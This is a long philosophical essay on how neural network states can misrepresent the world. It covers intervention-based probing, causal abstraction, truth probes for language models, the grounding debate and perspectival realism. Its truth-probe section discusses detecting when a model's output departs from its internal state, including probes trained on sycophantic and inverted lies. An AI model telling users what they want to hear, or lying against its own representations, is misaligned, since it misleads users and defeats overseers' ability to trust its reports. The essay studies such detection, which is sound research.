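*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, applies the problem to interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. Researchers often look for a direction that is active if and only if horses are present. Wentworth points out that even a state that does represent horses would fail this test, because the network will sometimes mistake a cow for a horse. Someone who lists everything that activates the state will find horses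 and a few dark cows. They may conclude that the state is polysemantic, meaning that it stands for several unrelated things, when it may stand for one thing and sometimes be wrong.

They suggest that researchers examine what training optimized a state for, as well as what activates it now. Wentworth doesn't claim that this is the right theory of function, only that it addresses misrepresentation, which he thinks correlational methods don't do at all. His judgment of those methods is a little harsh, since the Othello and taxi researchers did find mismatches between internal states and the world. But they could do so because they had already decided that the states were about the current board or corner. One reader of the dialogue rejected the appeal to optimization and proposed using bad predictions as the test of error.

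Applying the dialogue's suggestion to the horse state would mean measuring how activity in the state affected the loss on each training picture. If it lowered the loss on horses and raised it on dark cows, its activity on the cows is an error. If it lowered the loss on both, the researchers would have to check the labels. If the training set contained no cows at night, the measurements would not distinguish "horse" from "horse-like outline", and measuring more pictures from that set wouldn't help. Outside researchers usually can't make these measurements on commercial models, because they have neither the training data nor the intermediate versions of the network.

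## How can misrepresentation be tested for inside a network?

Researchers who lack a network's training data can still change its activations and observe what happens. They usually start with a puzzle, such as a state they labeled "horse" activating for a cow. The state may be mistaken, it may be polysemantic, or the researchers may have mislabeled a state that represents something horses and this cow share, such as a certain outline. A list of the inputs that activate the state could look the same in all three cases.

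Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* describes how interventions could tell such cases apart. She imagines that BERT, an early language model, has been trained further to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and that it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that BERT misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. Harding asks what it would mean for this to be true and how an experiment could test it.

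### Information, use and error

Harding proposes that a network's activations represent a property, such as a word's part of speech, if they carry information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the activations for a particular input can misrepresent the property. She takes these three conditions from views many philosophers share, and presents them as part of a theory of representation, not a complete one.

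Researchers can test for information with a probe, whose average loss on new inputs gives a lower bound on the information that the activations carry:

information ≥ H(Z) − loss

Here Z is the property and H(Z) measures how uncertain we are about it before seeing the activations. If nouns and verbs are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about part of speech.

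This condition distinguishes an error from a missing representation. If the activations carry no information about part of speech, they can't represent "waltzes" as a verb. For there to be an error, the activations must normally track part of speech but indicate the wrong one on this input.

### Ablate, modify and correct

Researchers cannot directly observe how a network's later layers interpret a set of activations, so Harding uses successful probes as stand-ins for those layers. An intervention on part of speech has to affect every successful probe that could plausibly resemble what the later layers do, because the layers might extract the information in any of those ways. It also has to leave probes for other properties almost unchanged, which she calls the control condition. Without this condition, an edit intended to hide whether a noun is singular might also disrupt the network's analysis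 of the sentence, and researchers would attribute the effect to the wrong property.

An *ablate* intervention makes the probes less certain about the property. If the network uses information about that property, its output should get worse in a way that reflects the loss of that information. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Without information about grammatical number, it should give each about 50%. If it switched to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output might be worse, but it would still distinguish singular from plural.

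A *modify* intervention pushes the probes' output toward an answer the researchers choose, which may be false. If BERT rejects sentences because it misrepresents a noun as a verb, then pushing a noun's representation toward "verb" should make BERT reject a sentence it previously accepted.

A *correct* intervention is a modify intervention toward the true answer. When the true answer is certain, every probe must give it a higher probability after the intervention than before. Harding says the activations misrepresent the property if the intervention improves the network's output in the expected way.

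All the numbers in the next table are invented. They describe two probes for the part of speech of "waltzes", a probe for tense, and the probability the network gives to "grammatical".

| Sentence and edit | Noun (probe 1) | Noun (probe 2) | Past tense | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The band played waltzes all evening", no edit | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Same sentence, ablate | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
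| Same sentence, modify toward "verb" | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| "John danced waltzes across the room", no edit | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| Same sentence, correct | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

Harding recommends testing for use on inputs the network handles well and for misrepresentation on inputs it gets wrong. The edits to the first sentence suggest that the network uses part of speech, and the tense probe shows no sign that they disturbed anything else. Correcting the representation of "waltzes" in the second sentence changes the output from wrong to right, so the network was misrepresenting that word. If the output had stayed near 0.31, the failure would have had some other cause.

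Suppose the researchers mislabeled the state, and it actually tracks the ending "-es", which "waltzes" shares with verbs such as "teaches". They could add a probe for the ending and look for an edit that changes part of speech but not the ending. If that edit repaired the output, the ending alone could not explain the failure. If no edit could separate the two properties, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. She also says her conditions do little to make content determinate, so they don't solve the disjunction problem.

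### What the procedure takes for granted

The correct intervention depends heavily on labels, because someone has to know that "waltzes" is a noun and that the sentence is grammatical to tell whether the output has improved. The other two interventions don't need the true answer for the sentence being edited, but training their probes still required labeled examples.

Harding's definition of misrepresentation may also be too broad. If both probes had given "noun" a probability of 0.7, and raising it to 0.9 had improved the output, the original activations would count as a misrepresentation even though they already favored the right answer. It would be more natural to call them weak. The taxi experiment that strengthened the signal for the true corner may have the same problem, because that corner was usually the most active already. Researchers could avoid this by also requiring the probes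 to favor a wrong answer before the correction.

Existing methods only approximate these ideal interventions. One method replaces a sentence's activations with those from another sentence that differs only in the property of interest. Harding points out that this assumes the network represents the second sentence correctly, which is the kind of thing researchers are trying to find out.

Another method, iterative null space projection, trains a linear probe to predict a property, removes the part of the activations that the probe relies on, and repeats this until linear probes can no longer predict the property. It can also remove information about other properties, and more complex probes can sometimes still recover the original one.

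Researchers can also change the activations in small steps that lower a probe's loss on the true answer, as the Othello researchers did to flip a disc. Harding suggests penalizing steps that change the predictions of probes for other properties. No one can train a probe for every other property, so she also suggests keeping each edit as small as possible. Researchers can decide how much change in the other probes' predictions to tolerate by measuring how much random edits of the same size change them.

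### A network that almost follows an algorithm

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defines error by comparing a network with an algorithm. Its main example is a task in which psychologists ask children and chimpanzees whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A simple algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then checks whether the two results agree.

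A network implements this algorithm if researchers can match its internal states to the steps so that changing a state has the same effect as changing its step. For example, changing the state for the second comparison from "same" to "different" should flip the final answer. An earlier experiment on a network that had learned the task found such a match only after rotating the activations, because no step corresponded to a separate group of neurons.

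Suppose the network matches the algorithm almost perfectly, but one pair of different faces puts it in the state it normally enters for identical faces, and it gives the wrong answer. According to the paper, it is natural to say that the network misrepresents the faces as the same. But researchers could write a second algorithm that includes this pair as an exception. The network would implement that algorithm perfectly, and under that algorithm its state would be correct.

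Error is therefore possible only if we prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. One reason to prefer it is that the larger system may treat the wrong answer as a mistake and tend to correct it. Another is that a simple algorithm may let us predict more. If a child can compare shapes and faces and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we can use the simple algorithm to predict that she can also do the task with arrows. Adding an exception for one pair of faces doesn't improve that prediction.

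The researchers still choose the algorithm, and without further limits they have too much freedom. The paper discusses a theorem by Sutter and colleagues about networks that solve a task and meet some other modest conditions. If researchers may match such a network's states to an algorithm's steps in arbitrarily complicated ways, the network implements every algorithm for that task. According to the paper, these are real implementations, but they don't all explain the network's behavior. The paper's test is how well they predict what the network does with new inputs. In one study it cites, simple linear matches helped predict how language models would handle variations on tasks they could already perform.

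Researchers can test a proposed algorithm by how well it predicts a network's behavior, and this can rule out an algorithm they like. But the test is better at detecting isolated errors than systematic ones. If a network treats every shape as identical to its mirror image, the hypothesis that it detects "same apart from reflection" would predict its answers to new shapes better than the hypothesis that it detects "same". By that standard, its states would be correct. We could call them mistaken only if we insisted that the task was to detect exact sameness.

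This approach needs fewer labels than Harding's because the algorithm determines the right value for each intermediate step. The researchers use their judgment earlier, when they choose the algorithm and the task.

### When does error become possible?

Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers talk about representations in brains and artificial networks. At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, so it cannot misrepresent anything. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image from left to right may reach to the wrong side of an object, but her visual states carry as much information about its position as before.

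At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to a goal or in a format that the system could use. A brain area that responds to faces may also respond to electrical outlets that look like faces. At Level 1 it represents "face or outlet", but if its task is to identify people, its response to an outlet can be a mistake. Errors are also possible if researchers assume that later areas can use only a weighted sum of the activity. Even the best weighted sum may classify some outlets as faces, although a more complex calculation could separate them. In both cases the standard for error comes from the researchers' assumptions, and Level 2 offers no way to settle a disagreement about the task.

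Level 3 requires that the state affect later processing or behavior. Researchers can start from a particular failure, such as a robot hand closing on empty air, and look for the state that caused it. If that state's effects would have been appropriate had an object been in reach, they have reason to say it misrepresents an object as being there. Harding's interventions test for representation at this level, whereas a probe alone reaches only Level 2.

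Level 3 requires fewer assumptions about what the system could use, but researchers still have to decide that closing on empty air was a failure. Evidence of a causal effect also does not establish exactly what a state represents.

Baker and colleagues also count "misuse" as a kind of misrepresentation. With the flipping glasses, the information about the object is intact, but the system uses it to guide the hand to the wrong side. It seems clearer to distinguish misuse from misrepresentation, as with networks that make an error despite a correct internal state. The visual state might be accurate while a later state, which guides the hand, misrepresents the object's position.

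### Truth probes

Many researchers want to find a state that marks whether a language model treats a sentence as true, partly so they can detect when the model's output departs from it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think it makes sense to look inside the model because we can't pay it for honest answers the way we can pay a person. Suppose we ask someone how likely a claim is, and she announces a probability x. We pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. If she thinks the chance is 0.7, she expects 79 cents from announcing 0.7 but only 70 cents from announcing 1. A language model can't receive the money, and we don't know whether it would care about it.

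Truth probes are harder to check than probes for a game board. Researchers usually train them on sentences labeled true or false, but they want to find out what the model treats as true, which may differ from the labels. As with the map in Llama-2, an error could be in the model's state or in the probe.

In an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two methods on the language model LLaMA 30b (described in their short online version, *still no lie detector for llms*). Azaria and Mitchell's method learns from sentences labeled true or false. Burns and colleagues' method uses no truth labels and looks for a feature that takes opposite values for a sentence and its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann found that both methods failed to generalize in very basic ways. For example, probes trained on affirmative sentences failed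 on sentences containing "not".

They also argued that such methods would be unlikely to succeed even if language models had beliefs. Part of the difficulty is that properties other than truth can separate true sentences from false ones. For instance, true sentences may be repeated more often, and a probe that had learned to detect familiar claims would misclassify a popular falsehood. Training the probe without truth labels doesn't remove this problem, because a sentence and its negation could also differ in familiarity.

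### Does a truth probe work on new sentences?

Later results suggest that the failure with negation depends on which layer is probed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) scores probes by the chance that a random true sentence receives a higher score than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on other sentences of the same kind. On negated facts, however, probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, while those from the middle layers generalized well.

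A score near 0 means that the probe separates the true sentences from the false ones almost perfectly but labels them the wrong way round. One explanation is that these layers mark whether the claim would be true without the "not". "Paris is not in France" would then get the same mark as "Paris is in France". If this is right, the state is correct about the simpler claim, and the researchers have mislabeled it, much as others did when they looked for black and white discs in a network that tracked "mine" and "yours". Researchers could test this by editing the state in an early layer and checking whether later layers respond as if the simpler claim had changed.

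*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion about negation. It hypothesizes that success depends more on the language model than on the probe, and sets out to compare Llama models of increasing ability. It counts a probe as generalizing if it scores above 0.5, which is a low bar for detecting individual errors. Success may depend on the layer as well as the model.

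Probes can also fail to generalize across tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) studied three language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Probes transferred between three sets of questions about general facts, but usually not to other kinds of tasks, and the directions for different tasks were often at right angles. This suggests that a model may track correctness with separate states for different tasks rather than one state for truth.

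*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found more overlap. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, did not work well on the five types. Probes trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on them, well below chance. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. The paper concludes from this that general truth directions exist.

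That last result doesn't by itself show that the model uses a general state for truth. Suppose activity along (1, 0) distinguishes true from false claims about geography, and activity along (0, 1) does the same for arithmetic. If geographical claims hardly vary along the second direction, and arithmetical claims hardly vary along the first, a probe that adds the two activations will work for both subjects. But the model might never combine those two states. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to edit activity along the shared direction and see whether the edit has the expected effect in both subjects.

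The same paper reports that the directions for sycophancy and for other types of truth are more similar in models before chatbot training than after it. A probe that works on one version of a model may therefore need rechecking on the next.

Most truth probes assign every sentence to one of two categories, even if the model has no information about it, so they can't distinguish a false representation from an absent one. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing methods rest on three flawed assumptions and propose a probe with more than two categories.

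### Standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein define an internal representation of truth as a mechanism that lets a model tag a sentence as true or false, or with a level of confidence, and use the tag to determine its output. They propose four standards for calling such a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

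Suppose a model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia. This representation fails the standard of accuracy, but so does any false belief, so requiring perfect accuracy would rule out the errors we want to detect. The other standards can help distinguish a false belief from a faulty probe. If the model treats the claim as true, it should treat "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" as false (coherence). The same kind of internal state should mark truth in other subjects, such as chemistry (uniformity), and changing the state should affect what the model writes about Australia's capital (use).

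These standards require labels to different extents. To measure accuracy, researchers need to know which sentences are true, and they should preferably use sentences the model is likely to get right. To measure coherence, they only need to know how the sentences are logically related. To test use, they can edit a state without knowing whether it is true, as long as they can say what output the edit should produce. Testing uniformity usually requires labels in several subjects, so that researchers can check whether the probe still works in each one.

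Coherence alone is not enough, since a model could consistently track what a fictional character believes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that we need to know which concepts are active, what claim they form, and what attitude the system has toward that claim. The concepts "Sydney" and "capital" could be active whether the model represents Sydney as the capital or as not the capital. Even the complete claim could be a belief, a goal or a supposition. If a user asks the model to imagine that Sydney is the capital, the resulting state isn't an error, but a probe that detects only content will flag it as one.

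## Do models trained on text represent the world or only text?

A language model that treats Sydney as the capital of Australia is wrong about the country, but it may accurately represent what people write. We have to know whether its internal state represents Australia or the text it was trained on before we can call that state a misrepresentation.

### Eighty false statements in a hundred

Suppose a training corpus contains 100 statements that begin "The capital of Australia is". Of these, 80 end with "Sydney" and 20 with "Canberra", and nothing else in the documents indicates which ending comes next. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of p and "Canberra" the rest, its average loss on these statements is

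loss = −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the model gives the falsehood a probability of 0.8. It would be 3.69 if the model gave the true answer a probability of 0.99. Training therefore pushes the model to give the falsehood a probability equal to its frequency in the training text.

After training, some internal state leads the model to favor "Sydney". Whether that state is accurate depends on what it is about.

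| Subject of the state | Content | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The text | "Sydney" follows these words 80% of the time | Accurate |
| The writer | This writer probably believes that Sydney is the capital | Accurate, if the writers are sincere |
| Australia | Sydney is probably the capital | Inaccurate |

The loss is the same under all three descriptions. If every document said "Canberra", the state would be accurate under all three, so we can tell the descriptions apart only where documents are wrong. The choice also matters to a developer who wants true answers, because if the state is about text, it contains no mistake to correct, and the developer has to train the model to do something else.

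### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, gives a well-known argument for the view that models trained on text represent only text. In Williams's retelling, two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A super-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at detecting statistical patterns, and it remembers a vast number of signals and the contexts in which they occur. One day it breaks the cable and begins answering one of the islanders with signals like those the other would have sent. It can reply suitably to a message about coconuts, but it has never experienced coconuts and cannot connect the signal with them. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't know what the messages mean, and that a language model trained only on text doesn't know what its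 text means either.

They also expected the octopus to give itself away, for example when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that language models often respond plausibly to such questions, and they consider a version of the story in which the islanders never notice the switch. In that version, the octopus's behavior gives us no reason to think its signals are meaningless, so the argument depends entirely on its lack of contact with coconuts.

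According to Williams, the argument is strongest if we assume that an internal state can represent something in the world only through causal or informational relations with it. One could reject that assumption and hold that a state can represent coconuts partly because of its place in a structure. One could also accept it but hold that contact through other people's words is enough. Bender and Koller were asking whether the octopus understands English, which may take much more than representing coconuts. So we could accept their conclusion about understanding and still think that a language model represents the world.

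### A correspondence with the world, or with word use

Williams explores the structural option in a 2026 paper in *Mind & Language*. He begins with evidence that language models have structural correspondences with the world. Besides the probes for space and time, he cites a study in which Abdou and colleagues gave three language models prompts containing color terms such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive". They compared the similarities among the resulting activations with the similarities among the colors, as measured in a standard system of color coordinates. The match was modest but statistically significant.

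Such a match isn't enough for representation, even when it is no coincidence. The way people use "turquoise" and "navy" partly mirrors how the colors are related, so a model whose states match the patterns of word use will also match the colors to some extent. If only the word patterns help the model make predictions, the match with the colors is a side effect. A correspondence could ground content if the model exploited it, which, as we saw, requires that the model's success depend on the correspondence.

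Text-bound models seem unable to meet this requirement, because what counts as success depends on the task, and everything these models receive and produce is text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to identify the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict the next word.

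Williams holds that a model that has only been through pre-training, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text, has the task of producing probable words. But he argues that the model could do this by using internal states that correspond to the world. For example, to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it might first represent the real capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth. Its output would be a prediction about text, but an intermediate state would have the function of matching the world. The model might also have no such step and link "Poland" directly to "Warsaw" because the words occur together.

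Williams proposes finding out which is the case by varying the two matches separately, using countries where they differ. "Nigeria" may appear more often with "Lagos" than with the capital, "Abuja", and "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". A model with only pre-training would succeed in this experiment by giving higher probabilities to the words people actually write. In their experiment on cities, Chen and colleagues scored such models on whether they named the right country. By Williams's standard, the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were.

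### When would predicting text require the facts?

Working out the true capital would not improve the model's predictions on the corpus of 100 statements, because those predictions require only the proportion of each ending.

Now suppose that the 20 true statements come from reference works and the 80 false ones from travel forums, and that the model can recognize the source. It can then predict every ending, and its loss falls from 0.50 to nearly zero. It might do this by learning two separate associations, one between reference works and "Canberra" and one between forums and "Sydney". Or it might store the fact that Canberra is the capital once and use it to predict what any well-informed writer will say, including in news from parliament, embassy addresses and legal documents. Storing the fact once takes less capacity when many kinds of text depend on it. This gives some reason to expect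 a model trained on varied text to have internal states about the world, except where almost every kind of document repeats the same falsehood.

This example also helps interpret Williams's experiment. If the model stores "Canberra" and later layers change it to "Sydney" for forum posts, strengthening the true answer in the earlier layer shouldn't harm its predictions. If no later layer makes that change, strengthening the true answer will make the model worse at predicting forum posts. Even then, the model might have a state for the real capital that it uses only for other kinds of documents. Researchers would therefore need to test several kinds of text at several layers.

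Another problem is harder to solve by experiment. Suppose a corpus names the capitals of 195 countries and gets five of them wrong every time. If the model has a mechanism that connects countries with capitals, a match with the documents explains its success in training for all 195 countries, while a match with the real capitals explains it for only 190. The mislabeled cows raised the same problem, except that the errors there came from labelers instead of writers.

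The reply on behalf of the labelers works here for the 190 countries, since documents usually name a city as the capital because it is the capital. For Australia, though, Sydney's size and fame explain what people wrote. Williams has shown that a text predictor could have states about the world, which is all he claims. But his account is least definite when the documents agree on something false, and those are the cases we most want it to settle.

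### The vector grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone could learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese words. He called the difficulty of connecting symbols to the things they stand for the symbol grounding problem. Language models compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of symbols, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call the version of the problem for these models the vector grounding problem. They ask whether a model's vectors can be about anything outside language without people to interpret them.

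Part of the confusion, they think, comes from the word "grounding", which researchers use for five different relations.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Images, sounds and movements associated with dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What another speaker means by "dog" |
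| Epistemic | Facts about dogs stored in a knowledge base |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect representations to other representations. Relational grounding, for example, can't determine which network of words is right, since many are equally coherent. A corpus could consistently but wrongly put Australia's parliament, its embassies and its prime minister's office in Sydney. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem is still unsolved.

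Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a process such as evolution or training must have selected the state because carrying that information was useful.

They think language models can meet the information condition through other people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we learned about it from others, and a language model adds one more link to the chain of testimony. Williams doubts this, because people constantly write about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional. His objection is good if the word "coconut" is supposed to indicate that a coconut is nearby, but weaker for general facts. People write that coconuts have hard shells without having one in front of them, and if the shells were soft, they would write that instead.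 In the Sydney corpus, however, if the forum writers would have named Sydney whatever the capital was, their 80 statements carry no information about the capital, and a model can learn about it only from the other 20.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it may serve by doing so, such as describing the world correctly. They use this distinction to explain how a model could meet the selection condition. A model can be wrong about the world only if it has an ultimate function, and they propose several ways it could acquire one.

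Their main candidate is fine-tuning, the further training after pre-training, when people reward accurate answers. In 2023 they also suggested that examples in a prompt might be enough. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-3 some color words with their numerical codes, then asked for the codes of other colors, such as cyan. The examples set a temporary standard by which the model's answers could be wrong. But the model's parameters don't change during this process, so whether it is the right kind of learning depends on a disputed comparison with ordinary training.

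In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough by itself for a model to represent the world. Their example is a model that learns to track the board in a game because this helps it predict legal moves. The Othello experiments support this, but Othello is an unusually favorable case. The list of moves fully determines the position, so the text can't be wrong about the board the way 80 documents can be wrong about Australia.

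### Human feedback

In fine-tuning with human feedback, reviewers compare answers, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reviewers know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, "Sydney" gets a low score because it is false. An internal state that still leads to "Sydney" therefore fails at something the model was trained to do, even though it would have succeeded in pre-training.

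However, reviewers can share the documents' mistakes. If 70 out of 100 reviewers believe that Australia's capital is Sydney, their feedback will make that false answer more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière could still call the answer an error, because they think a system can have the function of representing accurately even when it is inaccurate. For example, a prey animal's alarm response has the function of detecting predators even though it sometimes gives false alarms. The model could acquire the function of answering truthfully from other questions on which reviewers rewarded true answers.

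This seems right for the model's general ability to answer factual questions. It is less convincing for the state that produces "Sydney", because training never favored the truth in this case. We can call the answer a failure by the standard of that general ability, but this doesn't settle what the state represents. The reward model creates a similar difficulty, since the scores come from a network that learned only from text and ratings. An answer that merely looks true to reviewers can earn the same score as one that is true.

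### Images, tools and action

Coelho Mollo and Millière test the common expectation that a model will represent the world once it can see. They imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and every movement they make. Millions of people wear one from birth, and a network called the S-model learns from the recordings to predict the next few seconds. The S-model has all the sensorimotor grounding anyone could want. But like a language model, it is trained to predict the next item in a recording that people produced, and it never interacts with the things recorded.

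They conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding, though they accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does. Images may therefore help a model detect mistakes that it would miss with text alone, but they don't determine what the model is supposed to get right. If people often captioned photographs of the Sydney Opera House as Australia's parliament, a model trained to match pictures with captions would learn that mistake.

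A search tool gives a model more documents, and if it searches the same corpus, about four out of five results will give "Sydney" as the answer. But whether a flight booking succeeds depends on the world. An assistant that sends someone to Sydney for a meeting at Australia's parliament has failed, regardless of what is in the documents. On theories that base function on training history, though, this failure matters to the function of the model's states only if it affects later training or which systems people keep.

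Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point about robots. A language model that translates commands for a robot's body doesn't start referring to new things just because another part of the system moves. They see more promise in recent models that turn images and language into actions, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Training selects some of these models' states because they help the system choose actions with the right results.

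How much this changes depends on what the training rewards. A model that learned only to copy recorded movements would be close to the S-model, because it could match the recording perfectly and still fail to lift the cup. If the model were rewarded for lifting the cup, a state that put the cup in the wrong place would cause it to fail, even if that state agreed with every document. Rewarding physical success is the clearest way to judge a learned state by a standard that doesn't depend on what people wrote, although it is easier to apply to objects like cups than to facts like which city is a capital.

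When a model is one part of a larger system, we also have to ask which part does the representing. Suppose the model's internal state favors Sydney as Australia's capital, but the assistant checks a government database before booking and sends the traveler to Canberra. The whole system got the capital right, even though one component may have represented it wrongly. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether content belongs to the model, to a planning module or to the whole system over time, and suggest that different components might acquire content in different ways.

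### Does a language model represent anything?

Some critics think all these proposals give language models too much credit. In *Incentives or Ontology*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that transformers, the networks behind language models, model only statistical associations among tokens, not the world. Such a model puts "Socrates", "Plato" and "Athens" close together because the words occur together. They call the result a pseudo-ontology. Where the training data is sparse, the model fills the gap with a plausible continuation, such as the biography of a scholar who never existed.

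If Ackermann and Emanuilov are right, a model that answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital has only continued a pattern. The answer is false when we read it as a statement, but the model has no false representation of Australia. They are responding to a 2025 OpenAI paper that attributes hallucinations, or fluent false answers, largely to tests that penalize "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer. They argue that better incentives can't fix the problem, because the model has no internal representation of what it knows.

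Their experimental evidence comes from a Licensing Oracle, an external program that checks each claim against a structured set of facts and makes the system abstain if the claim fails. They report that it abstained with perfect precision. This shows that an external check can work, but not that the model contains nothing it could check against. The oracle also depends on its facts being correct. If they listed Sydney as Australia's capital, it would approve that false answer.

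The argument from architecture is weaker still. Othello-GPT and the taxi network are also transformers that learned only from sequences of tokens, yet they formed internal states that represented discs and street corners and affected their outputs. A network that learns from associations among tokens can therefore represent something besides those associations. Researchers have to test each language model to find out whether it has such states for Australian cities.

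In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that representations drive at least some of what language models do, and that the models don't rely entirely on memorization and a kind of randomized table look-up. He argues that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behavior. Behavior is robust if small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt it. A table with a separate entry for each wording of a question would fail on any new wording.

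Unlike Shea, Yetman doesn't tie representation to success. If he holds his map of Toronto the wrong way round, he will reliably get lost, but he still has a map of Toronto. His view would make Williams's challenge easier to answer, because a text-bound model could represent the capital if it had robust behavior related to the capital, even if none of its tasks depended on the real capital.

That answers anyone who denies that language models have representations, but not someone who thinks they represent only text. Yetman is explicitly neutral on that question. A state that favors "Sydney" could meet his conditions with respect to what documents say, and it would then be a real and accurate representation of what they say. To show that it represents the capital, researchers would need evidence that the model's behavior follows the actual capital when the documents name a different city.

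## Can a representation depend on the system's own categories and still be accurate?

Even when a network's states are about the world and not just about text, they may divide the world into categories that come from the network's own training, such as "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT. These states can still be accurate about the world itself, and not only about the network's own version of it, as a simple example shows.

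Two small networks monitor the air temperature in a greenhouse. One decides how much to water the plants. After training, it has three states, which we can label cold (below 10°C), mild (10 to 20°C) and hot (above 20°C). The other runs an alarm and has two states, low (below 15°C) and high (15°C or above). At 12°C, "mild" is correct for the watering network and "low" is correct for the alarm network. The watering network's state would be wrong if "hot" were active at that temperature.

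| Temperature | Correct state, watering network | Correct state, alarm network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | cold | low |
| 12 | mild | low |
| 17 | mild | high |
| 25 | hot | high |

The cutoffs at 10 and 15 degrees come from the networks. Nothing special happens to the air at those temperatures, and different training might have put the cutoffs elsewhere. Similarly, the taxi network learned to group corners by their legal moves because of its task. But once the cutoffs are set, the temperature determines which state is correct.

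Neither scheme is a coarser version of the other. The watering network separates 8 degrees from 12 but not 12 from 17, and the alarm network does the reverse. We can still combine them: if "mild" and "low" are both correct, the air is at least 10 degrees and below 15, a narrower range than either state gives alone. The schemes can also conflict, because both describe the same air temperature. No temperature is both below 10 and at least 15, so if "cold" and "high" are active together, we know without a thermometer that at least one of them is wrong.

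The example requires only that the temperature not depend on where the two networks set the boundaries between their categories. It leaves open the larger question of whether any standard of error could be independent of every standpoint.

### Relevance and accuracy

Ruyant (2020), in *Perspectival realism and norms of scientific representation*, distinguishes norms of relevance from norms of accuracy, and this distinction explains why the example works. He applies it to scientific theories, which he treats as collections of models, and to the communities that use them. Norms of relevance determine what a model can be about and how it categorizes those things. Norms of accuracy determine what must be true for the model to be right. For example, a model made up of H₂O molecules is relevant only if its target is water, and accurate only if that water consists of H₂O molecules.

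He then defines the truth of a theory by a condition that must hold for every context of use C, every target T and every model M in the theory:

Relevant(C, T, M) → Accurate(C, T, M)

The arrow means "if, then", so a theory is true if its models are accurate whenever they are relevant. Failing to describe combustion doesn't make a theory of optics false, because its models aren't relevant to combustion. But we want to be able to call the phlogiston theory of combustion false, not just irrelevant, so it must be possible for a model to be relevant but inaccurate.

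The watering network's states are relevant to air temperature, and "mild" is accurate if that temperature is between 10 and 20 degrees. If "hot" is active at 12 degrees, the state is relevant but inaccurate. None of the states is about soil acidity, so the network makes no error about it.

Ruyant calls the view that norms of relevance vary between communities while norms of accuracy are objective "relevance perspectivism". For example, fishermen, chefs and biologists sort fish into families differently. A fisherman's categories depend on the activity of fishing, but what he believes about the fish in each category may still be objectively true. Accuracy perspectivism is the reverse view, that norms of accuracy vary while norms of relevance are objective. Music magazines agree about what counts as an album but publish different lists of the year's best, and each list may be accurate by its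 own magazine's norms. Under full perspectivism, both kinds of norm are relative.

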